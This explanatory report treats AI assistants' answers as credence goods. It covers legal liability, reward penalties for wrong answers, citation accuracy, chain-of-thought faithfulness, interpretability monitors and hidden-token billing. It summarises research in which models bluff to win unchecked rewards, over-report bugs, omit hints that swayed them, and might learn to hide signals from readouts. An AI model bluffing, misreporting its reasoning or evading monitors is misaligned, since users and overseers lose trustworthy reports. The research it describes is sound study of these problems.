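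In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline had to pay damages for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's written policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

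Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the airline's own policy showed that the answer was wrong, and the difference in fares measured the loss. The answer had also become an experience good, because the refused refund revealed the error. To prove her case, the designer would first need a court to decide whether her clause was enforceable, which is the expense she was trying to avoid. She would then have to show that the company behind a general assistant owed her the same care about her employer's contract as an airline owes its passengers about its own fares. *Moffatt* does not settle that, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

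### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it easier to win compensation for some kinds of harm from software. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. National parliaments must write it into national law, and according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer.

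Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. This matters for AI because companies often revise their models. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker had not foreseen and also changes or increases the hazard.

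The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. According to an explanatory recital, the definition covers AI systems that customers use through the cloud.

The person who sues still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules help her. Once she has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results or records of known errors that a user never sees. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

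The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It also covers lost income that follows from an injury, but not purely financial losses. If the designer's former agency had sued her, she could not have used the directive to recover the damages or legal fees. The tenant who paid a solicitor to read her one-page lease has no claim under it either. The directive leaves contract and negligence claims under national law untouched, so the designer and the tenant might still try those.

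A patient who took a harmful dose on an assistant's advice has suffered a kind of harm the law covers, but the recital that includes AI systems also states that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is information or a defect in the software that produced it. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that its assistant's text is like the column. The patient could reply that an assistant, unlike a newspaper, composes the advice itself, so the fault lies in how the software works. The patient's argument seems stronger,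 since the recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, none of which generates new text in response to a question.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on a company's fault. In some countries, such claims can include financial losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough. Recent break-ins by AI agents have driven much of this debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, says that legislators see the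 incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. The victim of a break-in knows about it, so rules written for break-ins may do little for someone who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong.

### State lawsuits, disclaimers and insurance

A government can sue on behalf of people who do not know that an answer harmed them. American states can generally challenge misleading marketing without proving what happened to each customer. If a company advertised its assistant's legal answers as reliable, a state could test a thousand of them and compare the results with the advertisement.

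Companies try to limit their liability through their terms of service. In its terms of use from late 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. For most users outside Europe, it also capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, whichever was greater. JPMorgan likewise makes the client bear losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

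In the European Union, a contract cannot exclude liability under the new directive. A warning may still help the company, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presented it. A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm, and ignoring a clear warning might count as fault. But if a warning appears under every answer, the designer cannot use it to tell which answers are guesses.

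Insurance could strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to prevent errors. If the premium is the same whatever the model does, the insurer bears the cost of bad answers and the company has little reason to prevent them. Some insurers do not want to bear that cost. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

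Some insurance cover depends on measured accuracy. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, had launched a policy for companies whose AI tools underperform. A single error does not trigger a payment, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could. The policy protects the company that uses the chatbot, not the person who asked it a question, but it does require someone to measure the chatbot's accuracy, and that measurement does not depend on users noticing that an answer was wrong.

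### A penalty inside the reward

In training, a penalty for wrong answers works like a liability rule, with points in place of money. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a penalty that depends on how confident the user wants the model to be. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence target. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

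p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This expected score is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model does best to answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 at 90%. If the model has a 30% chance of being right about the non-compete clause and the target is 75%, its expected score for answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

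Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to these established tests and stating in each question how confident a model should be before answering.

A model without a stated target may answer even when its confidence is very low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under the formula, that is the right policy if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points, a penalty far too small for a decision about changing jobs.

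Training a model to follow different targets proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, researchers used the penalties from the formula, but the model abstained equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to one step in a common training method. The method generates several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, which lie 5 points either side of their average. After the division, the model receives +1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no additional effect on training.

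He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties then made training unstable, so the team gradually scaled down all the scores for high targets. At a target of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer fell from 9 points at the start of training to 0.9 at the end, and the reward for a correct answer fell from 1 point to 0.1. The ratio stayed the same, so the confidence above which answering raises the expected score did not change.

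Their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, did learn to adjust to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still about 9 points below the 90% the user had asked for.

### When most errors go unnoticed

All this assumes that the grader catches every error. In the earlier bluffing example, a confident answer scored 1 unless the rater caught a mistake, and then it scored 0. Now let a caught mistake cost L points. If the rater catches a wrong answer with probability q, the confident answer scores on average

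1 − q(1 − p)(1 + L).

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the rater catches one error in five, its expected score is 1 − 0.14(1 + L). Abstaining scored 0.6 in that example, so it scores higher than answering only if L is greater than 0.4/0.14 − 1, or about 1.9.

On Kalai and colleagues' scale, where abstaining scores 0, the penalty has to rise to 1/(q(1 − t)) − 1 to keep the target at t:

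| Confidence target | Rater catches every error | Rater catches half | Rater catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 75% | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 | 49 |

If a developer ignores this and keeps the penalty at 3 when the rater catches only one error in five, the model has no incentive to admit that it doesn't know. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, more than the model would earn by abstaining.

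Raising the penalty to 19 fixes that problem but creates others. If the same penalty applies to questions that raters can check perfectly, the model will answer those only when it is more than 95% sure, even though people could easily catch its mistakes.

Graders also reject some right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a program that looks for an exact match will fail a valid answer if its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. With a penalty of 19, a grader that wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty lowers the average score for a right answer to 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. The model then gains nothing by answering, even when it is certain. Graders that impose large penalties therefore need to be very accurate, as do courts that award large damages.

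### Bugs that a test can confirm, and correctness that it cannot

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for a claim that nobody checks. Their models judged whether short Python programs were correct. A model could call a program buggy and give an input that made the program fail, which an automatic check could confirm. If the model called the program correct, it received the reward without a check. The researchers had planted the bugs, so they knew when a model falsely called a program correct.

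Suppose a model earns b points for calling a program correct and r points for a confirmed bug, and it finds a valid failing input in a share p of its attempts. If the program is buggy, bluffing that it is correct always earns b, while an honest attempt to find the bug earns pr on average. The model should therefore stay honest if pr is greater than b. One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of attempts before this training, so a confirmed bug had to earn at least 1.36 times as many points as an unchecked "correct".

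The rule worked well. The researchers also tried it on logic puzzles and on school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". No run above the threshold collapsed, that is, ended with the model almost never giving the honest verdict. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the models became better at finding valid proofs before bluffing took over. When the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, so that getting better did not increase the reward, every run below the threshold collapsed.

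Too much reward for finding bugs was also harmful. At three times the threshold, the two code models recognized correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time. As in defensive medicine, they had learned to report faults that weren't there, because the reward for reporting them was so high. At twice the threshold, both models still did about as well on correct programs as before training. These experiments suggest that a developer has some room for error in setting the reward, but not much.

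In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers examined a model's internal activity after it had begun to bluff. A simple readout of that activity, fitted before the training, could still identify the true verdict. The model still had the information, so better knowledge would not have stopped the bluffing.

### Auditing a sample

A developer who can afford only a few expert checks can keep penalties small by training the model only on the checked answers. Suppose an employment lawyer checks a random 5% of a model's answers and catches every error in them. If the unchecked 95% each earn a full point by default, a confidence target of 75% requires a penalty of 79 points. If the developer leaves the unchecked answers out of training, a penalty of 3 points is enough.

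Courts have no equivalent, because a company keeps its subscribers' money whether or not anyone examines the answers they receive. The method also fails if the model can predict which questions the lawyer will receive. And it depends on the lawyer judging the answers correctly, which takes time for a question about a non-compete clause and may be impossible where the law is unsettled.

The same sample can be used to hold a company to account. If the lawyer checks 400 confident answers and finds that 20% are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%. A regulator could base a fine on that rate, or an insurer could use it to set the company's premium. The company would be liable for a pattern of answers, so nobody would have to establish which users suffered and how. The audit should also count needless refusals, because otherwise the company could avoid the fine by referring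 every user to a solicitor.

### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Abstaining doesn't show the degree of doubt. The designer might have found "probably void, but I would put it at only 60%" more useful than silence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The model's reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence.

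If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while stating 30% scores 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09. A model that honestly states its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the model cannot score higher by choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to state. This would not hold for every scoring rule. If the penalties for misplaced confidence are unlimited, the safest choice can be to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence in it.

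On the questions used for training, which required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on the same questions with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%, so the extra honesty came with little loss of accuracy, at least where the developer had an answer key.

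### Does honesty carry over to questions without an answer key?

Penalties and Brier scores both require someone to know whether the answer was right. The training data usually won't include the designer's question with a verified answer, so she benefits only if the model applies what it learned from other questions to hers.

There is some evidence that honesty carries over from one kind of checkable question to another. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. Their training helped on unfamiliar questions, but the gap was still seven times as large as on familiar ones.

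Other results are less encouraging. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward cut a model's calibration error on trivia and general knowledge from 42% to 16%, but on school mathematics the error went from 32% to 33%. The model did get better at ranking its mathematics answers, though still no better at stating how likely they were to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it was more confident in the right one 67% of the time, up from 54%. *CalibraRL* (2026) also reports that abstention learned on one set of questions carried over to others by varying amounts.

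These tests all use questions with known answers, because nobody could compute the error otherwise. They show that a model can be honest about unfamiliar subjects, but not that it will be honest when nobody can check. A model that learned a general habit of reporting its own doubt would do well on them, but so would one that learned to be careful only with questions that look like a quiz. The truthfulness test on which Liang and colleagues' shop assistant improved has the same limitation.

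Developers also train assistants on questions without an answer key, using raters' preferences. If those raters reward confident guesses, they teach the assistant to bluff, even as another part of the training teaches it to be honest. Bottman and Oblomkov found that training on one kind of question affected answers to another. Rewarding models for calling correct programs correct also pushed them towards calling buggy programs correct. In some runs just above the threshold, honesty on buggy programs fell almost to zero before it recovered. When the researchers trained a model on buggy programs alone, honesty rose from the start. By analogy, rewarding confidence on easy legal questions might make a model more confident on hard ones.

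To test this, researchers could use questions that will soon have answers, such as how courts will rule in pending employment cases. They would train one copy of a model on settled legal questions with a Brier reward and another with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Both copies would then receive the same preference-based training on open legal questions, rated by people who cannot check the answers. Each copy would state its confidence about the pending cases, and the researchers would score it after the courts ruled. If the first copy were still better calibrated, its honesty would have carried over to open questions and lasted through training by those raters. However, disputes that reach a judgment are probably closer than most, so a model that is calibrated on them could still be overconfident about an ordinary clause like the designer's.

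## Verifiability: what showing the work can prove

Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a mechanic who hands over the old part with the bill shows the driver that he replaced something, but she can't tell whether it needed replacing unless she knows enough about cars to inspect it. The part may not even prove that he did the work, because he could have taken it from another car, as Kerschbamer and Sutter note in a 2017 survey of credence goods experiments.

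AI assistants show users a lot of their work, such as links, search logs and pages of reasoning. The designer with the non-compete clause can look at all of it and still not know whether the clause is enforceable.

### Input, outcome and need

Kerschbamer and Sutter observe that verifiability requires proof of inputs, meaning what the expert supplied, while liability requires proof of outcomes. Neither proves need, which is whether the customer's problem called for that service. For the designer, the input is the assistant's research, the outcome is whether its answer is right, and need is whether her question called for that research. An assistant could do research and accurately quote California's ban on non-compete clauses to a designer who needed research on Texas law because her contract falls under it.

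The usual ways of showing an AI's work differ in what they prove:

| What the user sees | Input | Outcome | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Partly, since the model may have misread the page | Only if the source supports the claim and is itself right | No |
| Log of searches | Yes, if the log is genuine | No | Only to an expert who notices what is missing |
| Visible reasoning | Partly, since it may omit what decided the answer | Only if the user can check each step | Only to an expert |
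| Machine-checked proof | Not needed | Yes, for the formal statement | No |

Proof of input alone may not be worth much. In the laboratory, verifiability was perfect and buyers were hardly better off.

### Citations

Links to pages that don't exist are now rare when assistants search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which examined real conversations and controlled tests with four companies' models, reports that 1–2% of cited links were invented. But a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

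*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from the summaries that Google places above its search results. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text that the researchers could retrieve. If errors are independent, an answer that makes five claims has about a 56% chance that all five are supported. The quality of a source was largely unrelated to the accuracy of the claims attributed to it, so a designer cannot assume that a claim is accurate because it links to a government website.

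Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse in a test of 14 models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that at least 94% of the links from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching lowered that rate. GPT-5.4's sources supported 79% of its cited claims when it could use its tools only twice, but 17% when it could use them up to 150 times. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. A user who takes a long list of sources as a sign of care would have trusted the worse reports more.

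These scores are probably too harsh, because an automated judge failed any claim that the source did not address or addressed unclearly, and the method assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. Another benchmark, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The measured rate depends on the task and on how strictly citations are judged.

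Even imperfect citations give the designer something she can check. She can't judge whether her non-compete clause is void, but she can open the cited statute and see whether it mentions such clauses. The citation is therefore an experience good for her, although the advice is still a credence good.

### Search logs

A log of what a model looked up can show more about where its claims came from than its citations do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, between 14% and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in pages that the model had found but never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page from the search, so they probably came from the model's memory. Those claims were the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 on an automated rating of factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported.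 An assistant that marked such claims as "from memory" would warn users that they tend to be less accurate.

A log lists the pages that a model retrieved, not the ones it used or understood. It may also be missing the search that matters most to the designer, such as one for which state's law governs her contract, a gap that an employment lawyer would notice at once.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what led to the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested faithfulness in several ways, including inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not been relying on that reasoning. Models' reliance on their reasoning varied a great deal between tasks, and larger models gave less faithful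 reasoning on most of them.

Newer models, trained to reason at length, also leave out some of what influences their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

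The designer may hint at the answer she wants without meaning to. If she writes that she hopes the clause is void, the model may lean that way and then list three legal arguments without mentioning her hopes. Suppose that users' wishes sway a fifth of answers and that the model admits this in its reasoning in a quarter of those cases. If she finds no admission, the chance that her wishes swayed the answer falls only from 20% to 16%, so reading the reasoning has told her very little. An admission would be much more informative. For example, Fable 5's working notes revealed the repeated runs that its report had played down.

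Preference-based training may be part of the problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models disclosed such influences much more reliably than ordinary models did, and presents some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. This would make sense if raters dislike reading that an answer was chosen to please them. However, the tasks were artificial and covered only this aspect of faithfulness.

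Later research still gives reason for doubt. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work in which models' reasoning appeared faithful but omitted key factors, with large differences between model families. Users often can't read the full reasoning because companies show them only a summary.

Users can still catch some unfaithful reasoning by asking the question both ways. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of it, which is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and finds different arguments for each. The designer could ask in one conversation whether her clause is enforceable and in another whether it is void. If she gets a well-argued "yes" both times, she knows the arguments did not decide the answer. Two consistent replies would prove much less, since a model can be consistently wrong.

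### Readings of a model's internal states

A model's internal activity sometimes contains information that its text leaves out. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, a simple readout of that activity could still identify the true verdict after the model had begun to bluff. Such readings are evidence about the model's honesty, not about input, outcome or need. They can show that a confident answer conflicts with the model's own estimate, but they would not reveal an error the model makes because it has never encountered a recent ruling.

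*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

When faults are rare, a monitor must be very accurate for its flags to be reliable. Suppose that 2% of answers are bluffs and that a monitor flags 90% of the bluffs and 5% of the honest answers. Only about 27% of the flagged answers would be bluffs. Such a monitor might be good enough for choosing which answers a lawyer should review, but not for telling the designer that her assistant lied to her.

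Like calibration, a readout may work less well on open legal questions than it does when researchers test it on questions with known answers. If a company rewarded a model for passing the readout, the model might learn to hide the signal instead of becoming more honest. Unless the model's weights are public, users have to trust the company to take the reading and report it truthfully.

### A proof that referees could not finish checking

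In 1998, the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with very long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations, which made the proof a credence good even for experts.

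Hales and his collaborators then rewrote every step so that a small program could check it. They finished in 2014, and nobody has to trust Hales or the referees any more.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement is Kepler's conjecture. It is a few lines long and limits how many spheres of radius 1 can have their centres inside a large ball of radius r. The limit is πr³/√18, or about 0.74r³, plus a term that matters less as the ball grows. The definition requires the centres to be at least 2 apart so that the spheres don't overlap. If it had mistakenly required 3, the program would have accepted a much easier proof, because comparing volumes shows that at most about 0.30r³ centres would fit.

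The designer's question is hard to treat this way because stating it formally would require someone to define when a restriction on future work is reasonable, and she needed a lawyer to tell her that.

### Paying for reasoning that the customer cannot see

AI providers can also overcharge in the literal sense. Business customers usually pay by the token, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI and Google documentation confirming that both companies charge for reasoning tokens as well as the answer. One request in that paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the answer were 300 tokens long, the customer would pay for nearly nine hidden reasoning tokens for every token she could read.

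*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways for a company to exploit this. It could overstate the number of tokens, which is overcharging, or pad the reasoning with useless text, which is overtreatment. The company could still pad the reasoning even if the customer could read every word.

Researchers have proposed audits of token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks the hidden tokens on the customer's behalf. Predictive auditing instead estimates how much reasoning a request should have taken. Similarly, chambers of commerce publish standard times for some repairs so that customers can compare them with the bill. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues found in *Token Inflation* (2026) that an audit cannot settle the token count if its evidence comes from the company under audit, which chooses what to provide, just as a mechanic chooses which old part to show the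 customer.

Even when customers can see all the text, they can't be sure how many tokens the model produced, because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might produce it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the company reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer then pays twice as much for the same word and cannot prove that anything is wrong.

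Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A company that advertises a 20% lower price per token but reports 25% more tokens than it used earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

One remedy is to make companies disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that odd splits like "Da-ma-s-cus" stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. But a dishonest company could overcharge without finding the longest one. With a simple shortcut, the researchers could overcharge by up to 11.2% for a small Llama model when its settings allowed unusual tokens, though by only 0.28% under stricter settings. These experiments show that companies could profit from misreporting, but they don't show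 that any company does it.

Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore propose charging by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text cost different amounts, the company gains by reporting the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text to remove this incentive. If the bill adds up prices for individual tokens, each token's price must equal the total price of its characters. The company's profit then no longer depends on which split it reports, which is the condition that keeps a mechanic honest in the theory of credence goods.

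A company that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, would switch to charging $2.50 per million characters. Its average margin would stay the same, but it would lose money on answers that need unusually many tokens for their length, such as those in some languages other than English. The company might then have a reason to neglect users who write in those languages. With a 20% margin, 92.4% of the small Llama model's answers remained profitable.

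Charging by the character does not stop a model from writing nine paragraphs about the tenant's one-page lease. It also does little about hidden reasoning, since the customer can't count characters she never sees.

### Getting a cheaper model than the one advertised

A company could also advertise a large model and secretly run a cheaper one, charging the higher price for the cheaper service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers could detect this. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because it may be able to name only its model family, and the company can instruct it to give a different name.

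Comparing writing style can tell very different models apart. In earlier research, this method identified the right model about 98% of the time when the models came from different families, and about 80% of the time when they were a larger and a smaller model from the same family. But a company can also save money by compressing the advertised model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Cai and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish the compressed versions from the originals only about half the time, no better than chance.

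Compression that is hard to detect may also do little harm. On a broad test of knowledge, a large Llama model scored 78.2% before compression and 77.8% after. But a smaller one fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on difficult mathematics, so the loss can matter for some customers. Standard tests can also miss substitution because a company could recognize well-known questions and send only those to the genuine model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

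The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are a better fingerprint, but many companies don't disclose them, and the auditor needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. Secure hardware offers stronger evidence, because a protected area of the chip can certify which model ran. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%. But the company has to adopt the hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

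There is evidence that some unofficial resellers, which offer models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them, substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. Eleven of the 24 models on sale there failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. A failed check does not prove that a reseller intended to deceive, and the findings do not extend to the other 14 services.

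Auditors can test a reseller by comparing its service with the developer's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test that uses fingerprints of the developer's service as the reference. A customer who buys a closed model directly from its developer has no independent copy to compare it with, so she has to trust the developer about which model she is using.

### Whether shown work informs or persuades

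A link helps a user judge a claim if she opens it, or if true claims are more likely than false ones to have links. Many users probably don't open them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Some users who didn't click may have found all they needed in the summary, but they hadn't checked it.

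Sources can make an answer more persuasive without supporting it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that AI search tools that list many links often leave them uncited in the text, which gives a false impression that the answer has been checked. Similarly, in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to spot wrong answers.

A link can protect people who never open it if enough others do. When a popular Google summary misreports its source, one reader in a thousand opening the link might be enough to expose the error. But only the designer sees the answer she gets, so nobody else will catch an error in it if she doesn't check.

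An experiment could test whether links inform people or merely persuade them. Researchers would show people the same mixture of right and wrong answers with supporting links, with links to related pages that don't support the claims, or with no links. If the unsupportive links increased trust as much as the supporting ones, people would be responding to the presence of a link and not to its content. The researchers could then repeat the test with the relevant sentence from each source quoted beside the claim. A quotation would spare the designer from reading a whole statute, but it might leave out an exception in the next paragraph that decides her case.

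## Reputation, ratings and competition between assistants

If the designer cannot check an answer herself, she might rely on what other users think of the assistant. But a reputation can reflect only what those users noticed. Suppose drivers rate garages by whether their cars run. A garage that overtreats everyone by replacing every engine will get a better reputation than an honest garage that misdiagnoses one car in twenty, because all of its customers leave with working cars, while some of the honest garage's customers get oil when they needed an engine.

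*Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm can invest in quality. Customers never see the investment, only occasional signals such as a breakdown. If those signals arrive equally often whether quality is high or low, the firm never invests. If only low quality causes breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation invests to protect it, while one with a bad reputation may not invest. An AI company therefore has a reason to stop its assistant from inventing court cases, which judges notice and newspapers report, but much less reason to improve advice about clauses that nobody takes to court.

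Strong reputation effects can also reward the wrong thing. In California, private garages test whether cars meet emission limits, and drivers want to pass. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. They also responded to how often a garage failed other customers. A lenient garage therefore gains business, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no influence on its reputation. An assistant may likewise gain the designer's loyalty by telling her that her clause is void, as she hopes, but unlike the driver, she is the one harmed if that answer is wrong.

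### When the right repair looks suspicious

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, showed that an expert's wish to look honest can destroy a market even if he doesn't want to cheat. The mechanic in their model shares the driver's interests, unlike the one in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model.

Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to a driver and the wrong one costs her $200. Half of all cars need an engine and half need a tune-up. A good mechanic gains and loses the same amounts as his customer, but drivers think there is a 10% chance that he is a bad mechanic, who replaces every engine. They can see which repairs he did for earlier customers but not what those cars needed.

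If drivers could not see the earlier repairs, they would hire the mechanic. A good mechanic would always choose the right repair, which gains the driver $100. A bad one would be right half the time, leaving the driver $50 worse off on average. The driver would therefore expect to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85.

Once drivers can see his record, each engine counts against him. A bad mechanic replaces an engine every time and an honest one half the time, so every engine doubles the odds that he is bad:

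| Engines in a row | Chance that he is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

A driver who expects good mechanics to be honest will hire a mechanic only if the chance that he is bad is below two-thirds. A mechanic who replaces the engines in his first five cars would therefore go out of business, even though an honest mechanic has a 3% chance of needing to do this.

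Suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and the fifth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains $100 and never sees another customer. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses $200 but proves that he isn't the bad type, who never does tune-ups. If he values each future customer at 90% of the one before, keeping his business is worth $900 to him. The tune-up is then worth $700 to him overall and the right repair only $100, so he does the tune-up.

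The driver can work this out, so after four engines she expects a good mechanic to do a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one to replace the engine. She loses $50 on average in either case, so she stays away however much she trusts him. Four engines therefore end his business, which gives him the same reason to avoid the fourth. The same argument applies to the third, the second and the first, until nobody hires him at all.

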